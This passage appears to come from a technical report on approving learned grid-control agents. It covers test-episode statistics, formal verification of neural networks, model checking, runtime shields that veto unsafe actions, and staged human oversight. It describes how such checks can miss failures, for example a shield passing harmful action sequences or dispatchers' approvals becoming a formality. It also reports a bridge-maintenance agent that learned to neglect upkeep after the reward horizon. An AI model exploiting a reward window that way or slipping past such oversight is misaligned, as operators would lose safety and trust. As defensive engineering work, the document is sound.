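| 1,000 | 57 years | 0.3% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 172 years | 0.1% | 1.7% |

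A hundred episodes without a blackout are compatible with a two-in-five chance that the agent will lose the grid within a year. The improved agent of Pan and colleagues had no blackout in ten undisturbed three-day episodes. That result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent per episode, according to the exact formula, which is more accurate than 3/n for so few episodes.

The main obstacle is the supply of independent scenarios, not computing time. Dmitruka and Freivalds needed less than 24 minutes to simulate their tree on 100 scenarios, so 3,000 would take about 12 hours. But the small test grid's dataset has only 1,004 scenarios, which would support a bound of 0.3 per cent at best, and a weaker one once training has used some of them. Running the same scenarios again adds little. Cutting each four-week scenario into four separate weeks doesn't help either, because the bound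 per episode falls to a quarter while the number of episodes in a year quadruples.

One failure among 3,000 episodes raises the bound from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent. If the developers then correct the agent, the new version has no test record and needs new scenarios. Correcting and retesting it on the old scenarios until it passes would prove very little. The operator should also set the number of episodes before testing begins.

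The bound applies only to the distribution from which the episodes came. Suppose 3,000 clean episodes have shown that an agent fails in at most 0.1 per cent of cases like those in the simulator. If one real episode in 20 is of a kind that the simulator never produces, and the agent fails in half of those, the overall failure rate is

$$0.95\times 0.001+0.05\times 0.5=2.6\%$$

which is 26 times the rate that the test seemed to guarantee. No number of further episodes from the same program would reveal this. Results against an opponent can't fill the gap, because an opponent picks the worst moments and its success rate does not show how often such moments arise.

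An operator can at least set a separate number of test episodes for each condition that worries it. Three hundred episodes with midday overvoltages and no failures would support a claim that the failure rate under that condition is at most 1 per cent, however often it occurs during the year. Without a separate count, a rare condition might come up only twice in 3,000 ordinary episodes.

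## Proving limits on the agent's actions

Formal verification, unlike testing, deals with a whole range of states at once. An engineer writes a property, such as a limit on how far the agent may move a setting, and states the range of inputs over which it must hold. For a network f, a set X of inputs and a set F of acceptable outputs, the property is

$$f(x)\in F\quad\text{for every }x\in X$$

A verifier program then searches for a proof that the property holds for every state in X, or for a state in X that breaks it (a counterexample). If it runs out of time before finding either, the result is "unknown".

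### A property for the clock-rule network

The two-input network from the section on exact trees is small enough to verify by hand. Its output, negative when it absorbs reactive power, is y = −4h₁ − 8h₂, where h₁ = max(0, x₁ − 0.03) responds to the voltage deviation x₁ and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.875) to the hour x₂, as a fraction of the day. An engineer might reasonably want the agent to do almost nothing while the voltage is normal:

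$$-0.03\le x_1\le 0.03,\quad 0\le x_2\le 1\quad\Rightarrow\quad |y|\le 0.1$$

The simplest method, bound propagation, carries ranges through the network one layer at a time. Here x₁ − 0.03 lies between −0.06 and 0, so h₁ is always 0. Since x₂ − 0.875 lies between −0.875 and 0.125, h₂ lies between 0 and 0.125. The output therefore lies between −1 (−8 × 0.125) and 0.

That range extends past −0.1, so it doesn't prove the property. Bound propagation can return a wider range than the true one, so the property could still hold. But at midnight, when x₂ = 1, the output is −1, which is a counterexample. Solving 8(x₂ − 0.875) = 0.1 gives x₂ = 0.8875, or 21:18, and the property fails from just after that time until midnight.

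The engineer found the clock rule without suspecting the clock, because the property let the hour take any value. If the engineer had restricted X to the hours before 21:00, the verifier would have proved the property and the engineer would have missed the rule.

Now suppose the engineer requires only that |y| ≤ 1, perhaps because 1 is the most the equipment can absorb. The same calculation proves this for every hour and every voltage in the normal band. The proof is correct, but it covers only the limit the engineer specified, and the agent still absorbs reactive power every night when the voltage needs no correction.

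An approver should therefore ask where each limit came from. If an agent fails the stricter property, its developers could argue that it needs to act before the voltage rises, and then loosen the limit until it passes. A property about the direction of the action, such as never absorbing reactive power while the voltage is more than 5 per cent too low, is harder to dispute. The example network violates this property every night after 21:00.

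Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini (2025) point out in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations* that designers write safety properties by hand, which may not be feasible for complex tasks.

### How the methods trade precision for speed

Bound propagation can fail to prove a true limit, as a small change to the network shows. The changed network has a third unit, h₃ = max(0, x₂ − 0.95), which switches on after 22:48, and its output is y = −4h₁ − 8h₂ + 8h₃. With normal voltage, the output falls to −0.6 at 22:48 and stays there, so |y| ≤ 0.7 holds. But simple bound propagation combines the largest h₂ with the smallest h₃ and again returns −1 as the lower limit. No real state has that combination, because both units depend on the same hour.

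More precise versions, such as a family of methods called CROWN, keep track of such connections (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*). CROWN encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, so that the limits on the output remain formulas in the original inputs. The verifier can then adjust the slopes of some lines to tighten these limits. In the three-unit example, the best slope raises the lower limit only from −1 to −0.95, which is still not enough.

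The remaining step is to split the problem at 22:48. Before then, the third unit is off, and the lowest possible output is −0.6. After then, the second and third units are both on, and their formulas add up to exactly −0.6. Together, the two cases prove the property. This method, called branch and bound, always reaches a proof or a counterexample if given enough time, but the number of cases can double with every unit that might be either on or off.

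Mixed-integer programming makes those on-or-off choices part of an optimisation problem. Each undecided unit gets a variable r that must be 0 or 1. For h₂ the constraints are

$$h_2\ge 0,\quad h_2\ge x_2-0.875,\quad h_2\le 0.125\,r,\quad h_2\le x_2-0.875\,r$$

The constraints force h₂ to be 0 if r = 0 and to equal x₂ − 0.875 if r = 1, so they describe the unit exactly. A solver that minimises y therefore finds the true worst case and the state that causes it. For the original network with normal voltage, the worst case is y = −1, at midnight. The numbers 0.125 and 0.875 come from bound propagation, and tighter bounds usually make the solver faster. Giraud and colleagues still consider the method too slow for large networks, especially when the property involves the nonlinear equations of a power grid.

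In satisfiability solving, the engineer gives the solver the network's equations and the negation of the property, y < −0.1, and asks whether any state satisfies them all. Such a state is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, the limit holds. Reluplex, a well-known solver from 2017, handles ReLUs this way and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. The result is exact, but it is only a yes or no, so the engineer doesn't learn how bad the worst case is.

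Marzari and colleagues note that the verification problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method can need exponentially more time as the network grows.

### Proofs about security classifiers

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, present what they believe to be the first framework for verifying neural networks in power systems. Their networks classify a proposed pattern of generation and load as safe or unsafe, in most cases by the N-1 rule, but don't control anything. The researchers used mixed-integer programming to calculate how far the inputs could move from a given state before the classification changed.

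The network for a nine-bus grid had four inputs and three hidden layers of 50 neurons. The researchers started from the state with every input at its minimum, which is safe because the lines are lightly loaded. They proved that one version of the network classifies every state as safe as long as no input rises by more than 32.7 per cent of its range. But when they sampled a very large number of states, they found that the grid itself is safe only up to 31.7 per cent, so the network classifies some unsafe states as safe. The proof established how the network classifies states, but the researchers needed a separate calculation to check whether those classifications were correct.

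Setting 80 per cent of the network's weights to zero made the proof much faster. In one set-up, it took 2.1 seconds, compared with 473 seconds for the full network. The difference mattered more on a grid with 162 buses, where the network had 17 inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons. The solver had not produced a result for the full network after 50 minutes, but took 22 seconds for the reduced one.

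On this larger grid, the state nearest to zero generation that the reduced network classified as safe was 65.2 per cent away, while the nearest truly safe state was 66.2 per cent away. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis regard this as reasonably close. An operator might be less satisfied, because the network had classified as safe at least one state that the N-1 rule forbids.

The range of inputs must also be chosen carefully. When the researchers asked how much wind power the full nine-bus network would accept, the solver returned 97.4 per cent of the wind farm's capacity, although the true maximum was 92.5 per cent. The solver had set other generation and the variable load to zero, so another generator would have had to absorb the surplus wind power, which it couldn't do. Adding the balance between generation and load as a constraint lowered the result to 90.3 per cent. *GPU-Accelerated Verification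 of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) notes that grid properties must often include such physical equations, and shows how to write them in the form that modern verifiers accept.

Adding 1,152 counterexamples to the training data for the reduced nine-bus network also raised its accuracy on unseen states from 97.8 to 99.5 per cent. A classifier for the 162-bus grid also had to consider voltages and uncertain loads, and was much more fragile. It misclassified 9.5 per cent of test states, and in another 31.6 per cent, changing each input by at most 1 per cent of its range was enough to cause an error.

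### Power-flow models and voltage controllers

Giraud and colleagues worked with larger grids. Their networks take the loads as input and predict the cheapest way to run the grid within its limits, a task called optimal power flow. Some of the networks predict only the generators' settings and leave a power-flow solver to calculate the rest. A verifier can't carry bounds through the solver's repeated calculations, so the researchers could verify only the generators' limits. Other networks predict the voltage at every bus, and the line currents follow from fixed formulas that a verifier can handle.

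The researchers trained each kind of network in two ways. The first was ordinary training with penalties for breaching limits in the training examples. The second added a penalty based on CROWN's bound for the worst case over all permitted loads, from 60 to 100 per cent of nominal. They then ran a more precise verifier for up to 100 seconds on the smaller grids and 300 seconds on the larger ones. It tested one threshold after another to find the lowest that it could prove the network's violations would never exceed.

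For the networks that predict voltages, the worst voltage violations, as fractions of nominal voltage, were:

| Buses | Neurons in each of three hidden layers | Ordinary training: worst in 5,000 tests | Ordinary training: proved limit | Worst-case training: worst in 5,000 tests | Worst-case training: proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 100 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 | 100 | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
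| 300 | 150 | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 | 250 | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The figure of 53 times nominal voltage probably reflects loose bounds more than anything the network would predict. Worst-case training reduced it to 0.35. A violation of 0.05 occurred in testing, so that network's true worst case lies between 0.05 and 0.35. The 0.35 limit is a big improvement but still too loose to be a useful safety limit, since the whole band that EU rules allow on continental Europe's 300 to 400 kV network is only 0.15 wide. Giraud and colleagues accept that the figure may have to come down before widespread use. They describe all the operational constraints as verified, but for most of them they calculated a limit on the violation and did not prove that there would be none. They did prove that the 57-bus network never predicts an overloaded line.

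On the largest grid, worst-case training also made the network's predicted voltages less consistent with the loads it was given. The predicted voltages imply a load at each bus, which should equal the given load. The match across individual loads averaged 84.9 per cent for active power and 72.0 per cent for reactive power, compared with 89.5 and 81.7 per cent after ordinary training. The proved limits apply to the predicted voltages, which differ from those a real grid would have with the same loads.

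Some researchers build a stability guarantee into the design of voltage controllers instead of proving stability afterwards. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) restricts the form of the neural networks at different buses so that their combined response to voltage is monotone, which roughly means that the controllers as a group counteract a rise in voltage. The restriction guarantees a stable system whatever communication links the controllers have. The researchers tested the method with operating data from the University of California, San Diego's small grid.

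However, a guarantee of stability does not cover other properties. At any fixed hour, the clock-rule network also absorbs the same amount or more as the voltage rises, so requiring a monotone response to voltage would not rule it out.

Some studies use "verification" to mean something weaker than proof. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) checks its networks on samples, because the computation needed for formal verification rises steeply with the size of the system. Sampling can find counterexamples but can't prove that none exist, so an approver should ask which kind of verification a developer means.

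### What current tools can handle

The main comparison of verifiers is an annual international competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, held in Lisbon, which compared the tools' speed and the size of problem they could handle. The organisers ran every tool on standard cloud hardware, with standard file formats for networks and properties. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in the previous round also had to finalise their tools' settings before the final test problems became public.

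The shared formats let an operator export an agent once and try several verifiers on it. If a verifier reports a counterexample, anyone can confirm it by feeding that state to the network. A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check and could be wrong if the verifier has a bug, so running a second verifier from a different team gives some protection.

The number of neurons is only a rough guide to whether a proof will succeed, because the range of inputs matters too. As Giraud and colleagues narrowed the range of loads, the proved violations shrank, and for the networks that predict generator settings, nearly all approached zero. The grid agent that Dmitruka and Freivalds trained has 512 hidden neurons, fewer than the 750 in the largest network that Giraud and colleagues verified. It may therefore be feasible to prove something about one of the agent's decisions over a limited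 range of states, such as that it never splits a certain substation while a neighbouring line is out. No proof of this kind seems to have been published for an agent that chooses switching actions.

### Checking the agent and the system together

To rule out harmful sequences of actions, engineers have to verify the agent together with a model of the system it controls, which researchers call closed-loop verification. VNN-COMP focuses on the network alone, and Sasaki et al. report on a separate, complementary competition category for closed-loop problems in 2026.

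The usual approach starts from a set of states and calculates every state the system could reach after one decision, then after two, and so on. The network and the physics are normally too complicated to represent exactly, so the calculation encloses the possible outputs of each in a simpler, larger set. The excess can grow with every step until the set includes states the system could never reach. In *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2023) removed one source of excess by training agents that use a single linear formula within each box of the state space. This made verification up to 438 times faster, but their largest task had only 12 state variables, fewer than the number of lines in even a small power grid.

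If the model has a finite number of states and known probabilities, an engineer can calculate exactly how likely a bad outcome is. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) does this for an agent that maintains three road bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed). Every year the agent chooses one of four actions for each bridge: doing nothing (0 units), a minor repair (1), a major repair (2) or replacement (4). It has a budget of 10 units every four years. The agent is a neural network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons, and its reward favours keeping all the bridges standing at low cost.

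COOL-MC, the software, starts from the initial state and asks the network for its action. It adds every state that could follow, with its probability, and repeats this until no new states appear. Because the network always chooses the same action in the same state, only chance remains. The probability p(s) that a bridge will eventually fail, starting from state s, is then

$$p(s)=\sum_{s'}P\big(s'\mid s,\pi(s)\big)\,p(s')$$

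where π(s) is the agent's action and P is the probability of moving from s to s′. The value of p is 1 once a bridge has failed and 0 if year 20 arrives without a failure. A program called a model checker solves these equations for all the states together. The results were:

| Event within 20 years | Probability | States examined | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bridge fails | 3.55% | 27,856 | 51 s |
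| A bridge reaches critical condition | 11.9% | 13,766 | 20 s |
| A bridge reaches poor condition | 36.2% | 5,174 | 7 s |
| The budget runs out | 0.00012% | 27,033 | 57 s |

The best possible policy would have a zero probability of each of these events, so the agent was taking avoidable risks. The last row shows the advantage of proof over testing. An engineer using simulation alone would need about 2.6 million episodes, without the budget running out once, to support a limit that low.

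Gross also used the method to look for a rule much like the clock rule. The year has no effect on how quickly the model's bridges decay, but the agent receives it as an input. He changed that input so that it was always one of the last four years, and left everything else unchanged. The probability of a bridge failure rose from 3.55 to 7.5 per cent. He attributes the rise to the agent having learned to save money on maintenance near the end, because the reward ignores any failure after year 20, although real bridges have to last longer. Some of the rise may instead come from combinations of inputs that can't have occurred in training, such as newly built bridges in year 16.

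A grid operator could ask the same question about an agent's clock, but would need a much smaller model than the usual simulator. COOL-MC works only with discrete states and actions, and with agents that have no memory. The full bridge model has 156,579 states, and even the small test grid has far more switching configurations than that. Gross suggests building a small discrete model that keeps the essential features of the real system and using it to find faults in agents trained elsewhere.

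### When the model is wrong

The 3.55 per cent is exact for the model, but Gross made up most of the bridges' decay rates, and he warns against relying on the absolute figures. The model also assumes that the agent knows each bridge's true condition, although real inspectors' ratings of the same component can differ by several points. If real bridges decay faster than the model assumes, the risk is higher, and a more precise calculation wouldn't reveal it.

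The same applies to a grid. If the model sets a line's thermal limit 10 per cent too high, a proof that the loading never exceeds 1 still allows a real loading of up to 1.1. Engineers who know such an error is possible can require a loading of at most 1/1.1, or about 0.91, in the model. They can also treat an uncertain quantity as another input with its own range, although this makes the proof harder. Neither method helps with an effect that the model leaves out, such as a cascade that begins and ends within one five-minute step.

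Proofs about the network alone don't depend on how well the simulator represents the grid. In the example, the limit |y| ≤ 1 follows from the network's weights and holds for every input in the stated range. But such a proof can't show how the action will affect the voltage. Like a test record, it no longer applies once engineers retrain the agent. It also doesn't apply when a measurement is outside the stated range, which a separate program can check for while the agent is running.

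## Guarding the agent and giving it authority in stages

A program that watches an agent's measurements while it runs can also act as a shield, which checks each action the agent proposes and blocks or replaces unsafe ones before they reach the equipment. Because a shield only has to deal with the grid's current state, rather than the whole range of states a proof must cover in advance, it can guard agents that are too large to verify.

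### One action through a shield

Suppose line 11 is at 0.96 and the agent proposes to split substation 8. The shield takes the latest measurements, applies the split in a power-flow simulation and calculates every line's loading after the next step. Line 11 falls to 0.82, but a neighbouring line rises to 1.03. If the shield's threshold is 0.98, it rejects the action and looks for an alternative close to the agent's proposal. If it finds none, a conventional controller or the dispatcher takes over. In symbols, the action that reaches the grid is

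$$a_t=\begin{cases}\tilde a_t & \text{if } \hat\rho(\tilde a_t)\le\rho_{\max}\\ \text{the nearest } a \text{ with } \hat\rho(a)\le\rho_{\max} & \text{if not, and one exists}\\ a_{\text{fallback}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where ã_t is the agent's proposal, ρ̂(a) is the highest line loading in the simulation after action a, and ρ_max is the threshold.

This check does not cover the N-1 rule. To cover it for line failures, the shield also has to simulate the loss of each line after the action. On the small test grid with 20 lines, that means 21 power-flow calculations per action, or 4,599 for all 219 actions of Dmitruka and Freivalds's agent. At the speed of their simulations, this would take about 14 seconds, which fits easily into a five-minute step, but a real grid has far more lines and possible actions.

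Many designs fall back on doing nothing when they block an action, which doesn't help if a line is already overloaded. A strict shield could block an action that lowers the line's load from 1.20 to 1.05, because 1.05 is still above the threshold. A better shield would compare the result of each action with the result of doing nothing, and allow the action if its result is clearly better.

### A shield on the standard test bed

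*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a shield of this kind in Grid2Op. The agent could only do nothing or disconnect one line. It trained on the 14-substation grid and also ran, without retraining, on a larger grid with 59 lines. The shield simulated one step ahead. The main text describes a search for the nearest safe action, but according to the appendix, the shield replaced every rejected action with doing nothing, at a threshold of 0.98. Episodes ended after 200 steps, or just under 17 hours.

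Some versions were "hierarchical", which means that a learned policy proposed a goal for the grid's layout and a lower layer carried it out. In the stress test on the small grid, Malik took a line out of service and let each version cope. The averages were:

| Version | Small grid, line out: steps survived | Peak loading | Vetoes | Large grid: peak loading | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
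| Policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Hierarchy alone | – | – | – | 0.98 | 0 |
| Hierarchy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

On the small grid, the shield tripled survival, and the hierarchical version lasted to the end. But the shielded policy's peak loading still averaged 1.14, probably because the outage had already overloaded a line. The agent could only do nothing, which left the line overloaded, or disconnect more lines. Malik nevertheless describes the shield as enforcing safety whatever the policy does.

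On the large grid, every version survived all 200 steps, so the test was too easy to tell them apart. The policy alone did almost as well as the full system, and the hierarchy without a shield had the highest loading.

The hierarchy's contribution is also unclear. The appendix describes its lower layer as the shield itself, which would make the hierarchy nearly the same as a policy with a shield. The paper includes no comparison with an agent that always does nothing, and such an agent is hard to beat when the only alternative is to disconnect lines. The paper is a preprint that still contains a drafting note about replacing its figures, and its results need to be reproduced independently before an approver relies on them.

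The veto count is still useful. Malik treats frequent vetoes as a sign that the policy fits the limits poorly. In the stress test, the shield vetoed the ordinary policy about once in seven steps and the hierarchical one about once in 800. An operator can easily log this figure, though a low count may only mean that the agent rarely proposes anything.

### What a shield misses

A one-step check can pass every action in a sequence that ends badly. In the same study, an agent taking random actions with the shield active lasted only 102 steps on average under normal conditions. In Zetto and colleagues' experiments on the same small grid, an agent that did nothing lasted 847 steps. The scenarios may have differed, but the shield evidently let through a series of actions that was worse for the grid than doing nothing.

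Harm can also build up while the grid stays well within its limits. If the clock-rule agent absorbs reactive power every evening and lowers the voltage from 100 to 97 per cent of its reference value, the voltage stays well within its band and the shield never intervenes. The grid then has less margin for the next fault that pulls the voltage down. In Grid2Op, an action can also make a remedy unavailable until the cooldown ends.

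Malik suggests looking several steps ahead. Checking every sequence of three actions out of 219 would take more than ten million simulations. It takes far less computation to run the agent's own policy forward in the simulator for an hour, which is only twelve steps, and check the result. A daily limit on switching actions would also have stopped the kind of long drift that SupremaciaChina showed in the 2021 competition.

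Errors in the shield's simulator are harder to guard against. If the shield uses the same wrong thermal limit as the training software, it approves the overloads that the agent learned to cause. A threshold of 0.98 covers an error of only about 2 per cent. Malik's experiments could not reveal this weakness because the shield used the test bed's own model to predict the test bed's behaviour. Malik accepts that a real grid would need a fast and reliable substitute for that model. The shield should have a different model from the one used in training, and preferably some measurements of its own, since a faulty sensor will otherwise give the agent and the shield the same wrong reading.

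### Four stages of authority

Because neither tests nor a shield can rule out a bad surprise, an operator should hand over authority gradually. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, describe a principle from a safety standard, ISO 21448, that applies here. Engineers define the conditions in which a system may operate, detect when it has left them, and then trigger a safe fallback. A grid operator could combine this with four stages:

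| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to move up | Sign that it should move back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Logs what it would do, and nobody acts on it | Simulated effects match later measurements through all seasons; the agent copes with late and missing data | Proposals that engineers can't justify (return to the simulator) |
| Recommendations | Proposes actions that the dispatcher may carry out | Dispatchers reject wrong proposals planted in training; accepted actions have the predicted effect | Dispatchers accept planted errors, or ignore the agent |
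| Action after approval | Carries out an action once the dispatcher confirms it | A long record of correct predictions and few vetoes; a rehearsed handover to the fallback | Approvals arrive faster than anyone could check them |
| Bounded automatic action | Acts alone within listed states, actions and daily limits | The same evidence again for any wider bounds | Vetoes increase, or an action has an effect outside the predicted margin |

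Silent running tests the shield's simulator more thoroughly than it tests the agent. Every five minutes, the simulator predicts the next state from what the dispatchers did, which gives about 105,000 comparisons with real measurements in a year. These comparisons can reveal errors in the modelled currents and voltages, but not a wrong thermal limit, because the current on the line would still match the prediction. They also can't establish a low failure rate, because the agent's actions never reach the grid during silent running. Even 52 weeks without a failure would, by the earlier rule of thumb, leave a failure rate of nearly 6 per cent a week plausible.

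At the next stage, the agent acts only after a dispatcher approves, so the evidence has to cover the dispatchers as well as the agent. Even if dispatchers reject all thirty planted errors in a test, it is still plausible that they would miss one in ten. Their check can also easily become a formality. Comparing approval times with the minutes that operators normally need to investigate a problem would show whether this has happened.

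In the last stage nobody checks the agent's actions beforehand, so it needs a narrow list of permitted actions and a way to give up control. A low-confidence alarm could trigger this. Leaving the listed states should also trigger it, and need not count against the agent. Dispatchers need regular shifts without the agent to stay in practice. The operator should set all the thresholds before each stage begins. If the agent is high-risk under the AI Act, the duty of human oversight also applies.

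### Approving the agent again

Retraining produces a new controller, which should go back to silent running even if its scores have improved. This second period can be shorter if comparing the old and new decision trees shows where the policy changed and which old rules it kept through rehearsal. Repeating silent running is difficult for some designs, such as the voltage-control agent described in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, which receives periodic further training while in use. Under a strict approval process, each update would need approval before the updated agent could act.

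When the grid changes, such as when a new line enters service, proofs about the agent's neural network still hold because its weights are the same. However, the tests of the agent's effects on the grid no longer apply, and the shield's model is wrong until someone updates it. Maintenance changes the grid too often for a full approval each time, so the approval should list the grid layouts that engineers have tested. In any other layout, the agent should go back to only making recommendations.

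### Where learned agents stand in late 2026

Transmission operators mostly use tools for optimising network topology to get recommendations, and the best-documented tool does not contain a learned policy. NESO, Great Britain's system operator, found such tools partially developed and operational at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, but considers the technology to be at an early stage.

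*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version of TenneT's tool, which covers nine substations in part of the Dutch 110 kV grid. The tool calculates the flows for all permitted layouts and then optimises to find plans. Fairly simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. The first deployment used a fixed list of plans rather than new ones every day, because the calculation was slow and operators would have had to understand each unfamiliar plan before using it. The team could revise the list about once a month after reviewing new plans with the operators. An operator could restrict a learned agent to such a list, which would make its policy much easier to understand.

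Learned agents for this job are at an earlier stage. AINETUS, an open-source project hosted by LF Energy, offers reinforcement learning agents for switching and redispatch, with explanations and uncertainty estimates. AI4REALNET was still testing its code in February 2026 and planned to integrate the parts at RTE in April. Eric Veith told the University of Oldenburg's magazine that it will probably be a while before his group's agent can work in a control centre. He considers field tests on a real grid hardly feasible for now, and the group is discussing other uses, such as crisis prevention.

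The Swiss grid operator Swissgrid has gone further with a narrower task. It buys control energy, which is extra generation or consumption at short notice, to balance the system. In Swissgrid's own account, *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, Steiner describes how a tool that recommended purchases began making them automatically between January and May 2025. Operators were sceptical and hardly used the tool at first, and Swissgrid brought in interns to help raise its usage. The account does not specify the type of AI or give any error rates. The tool needed more use to build a track record, but a usage target also pressures staff to accept its proposals.

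Google had earlier given an AI system control of its data-centre cooling in stages. In 2016 a system developed with the AI company DeepMind began recommending cooling settings, which staff applied. In 2018 the two companies announced that the system was controlling the cooling directly, within limits set by the operators, who could take back control at any time. Mistakes in cooling are easier to correct than mistakes in grid switching, because temperatures change over minutes, while a cascading grid failure can be over in seconds.

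Chinese grid companies are running the most trials, though most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves or the state press. The voltage-control agent with periodic retraining was a prototype in the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu company, where it exchanged data with the control software every five minutes. The published evidence for it comes from numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid, which are closest to the silent-running stage. Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports a reinforcement learning pilot on the distribution grid of Xinchang County.

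*电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员* (张, 张 and 张, 2026) describes an assistant in Hangzhou that proposes plans for relieving heavily loaded equipment, while human dispatchers issue the orders. The local grid company credits the assistant with an 18.2 per cent increase in supply capacity but does not explain how it calculated that figure.

Shenzhen's system has more influence. 科技日报's *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026) reports that the system cuts the signals a distribution dispatcher monitors from 750 a day to fewer than 50, and that in 2026 it became part of the process for automatically restoring power after faults. In an earlier trial in the city, a separate system took 17 seconds to restore power automatically after a simulated fault (China Daily, 2025). Even the alarm filter needs careful approval, because a dispatcher can't respond to an important alarm that the filter has removed.

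In December, China's energy regulator put a project for AI-assisted dispatch of large city grids on a list of 93 pilot applications, according to *国网浙江电力6个项目入选国家能源局“人工智能+”能源试点项目清单* (徐 and 张, 2026). The project is to develop equipment for every step from sensing to control.

American laboratories are concentrating on language-model assistants. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is testing AI tools with Amazon Web Services in its control-room facility, and AZoM quotes one of the laboratory's researchers as wanting to "augment human oversight". The research institute EPRI (2026) offers an assistant that answers plain-English questions about alarms and network data. According to an article carried by Q92.3, Argonne National Laboratory's GridMind lets operators run grid analyses through conversation. These assistants can also be wrong, but unlike a control agent, they fail by inventing an answer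 or misreading a question.

### When many operators use AI

An agent could pass every stage and still cause trouble in combination with others. Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, simulated a grid on which more and more participants use AI. The participants are power producers and load aggregators, companies that manage the consumption of many customers. Each looks after its own payoff, with a large penalty for any mismatch between total generation and consumption. In each round one participant revises its decision and picks option a with probability

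$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{T u(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{T u(a')}}$$

where u(a) is the payoff and T determines how strongly the participant favours the best option. Bad options are unlikely but never impossible. Participants with AI could choose from all their options, and the others only from those close to their current choice.

The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each level of AI use. With one or three AI users of each kind, total welfare rose and stayed high. With six or more, it rose faster, but in a growing number of runs it then fell towards a much lower level. An AI user occasionally made a very large bad move, and the other users' options were too limited to compensate. When the researchers limited AI users to nearby options as well, welfare stopped falling in this way but settled well below the level reached with few AI users. Three other advantages of AI (faster decisions, more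 reliable communication and a stronger preference for the best option) did not cause a decline.

The result is weak as a forecast. The model leaves out line overloads and cascading failures, the paper is not peer-reviewed, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on. RAND's own summary refers to simulations of "a working power grid", which overstates how realistic the model is.

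Much of the decline may also come from the random choice of options. Suppose each decision by an AI user has a 0.1 per cent chance of being disastrous. If AI users make 100 of the 1,000 decisions, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.5 per cent, and if they make 900, it is 59 per cent. The researchers changed one capability at a time, so they did not test AI users with both a wide choice of options and a lower error rate.

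However, the gap it points to is real, and shields don't close it. Suppose two neighbouring operators each have an approved agent, and each agent tries to relieve a line by shifting power onto the same third line, which is at 0.80. Each shield predicts 0.95 and allows the action, but if both agents act in the same five minutes, the line reaches 1.10. Both agents would have passed if tested separately. To find and prevent such cases, the operators would have to run their agents together in a shared simulation and agree on which one may act first. This requires them to know about each other's agents, which is a practical reason to support RAND's proposal to make power companies report any use of AI in the electricity system.
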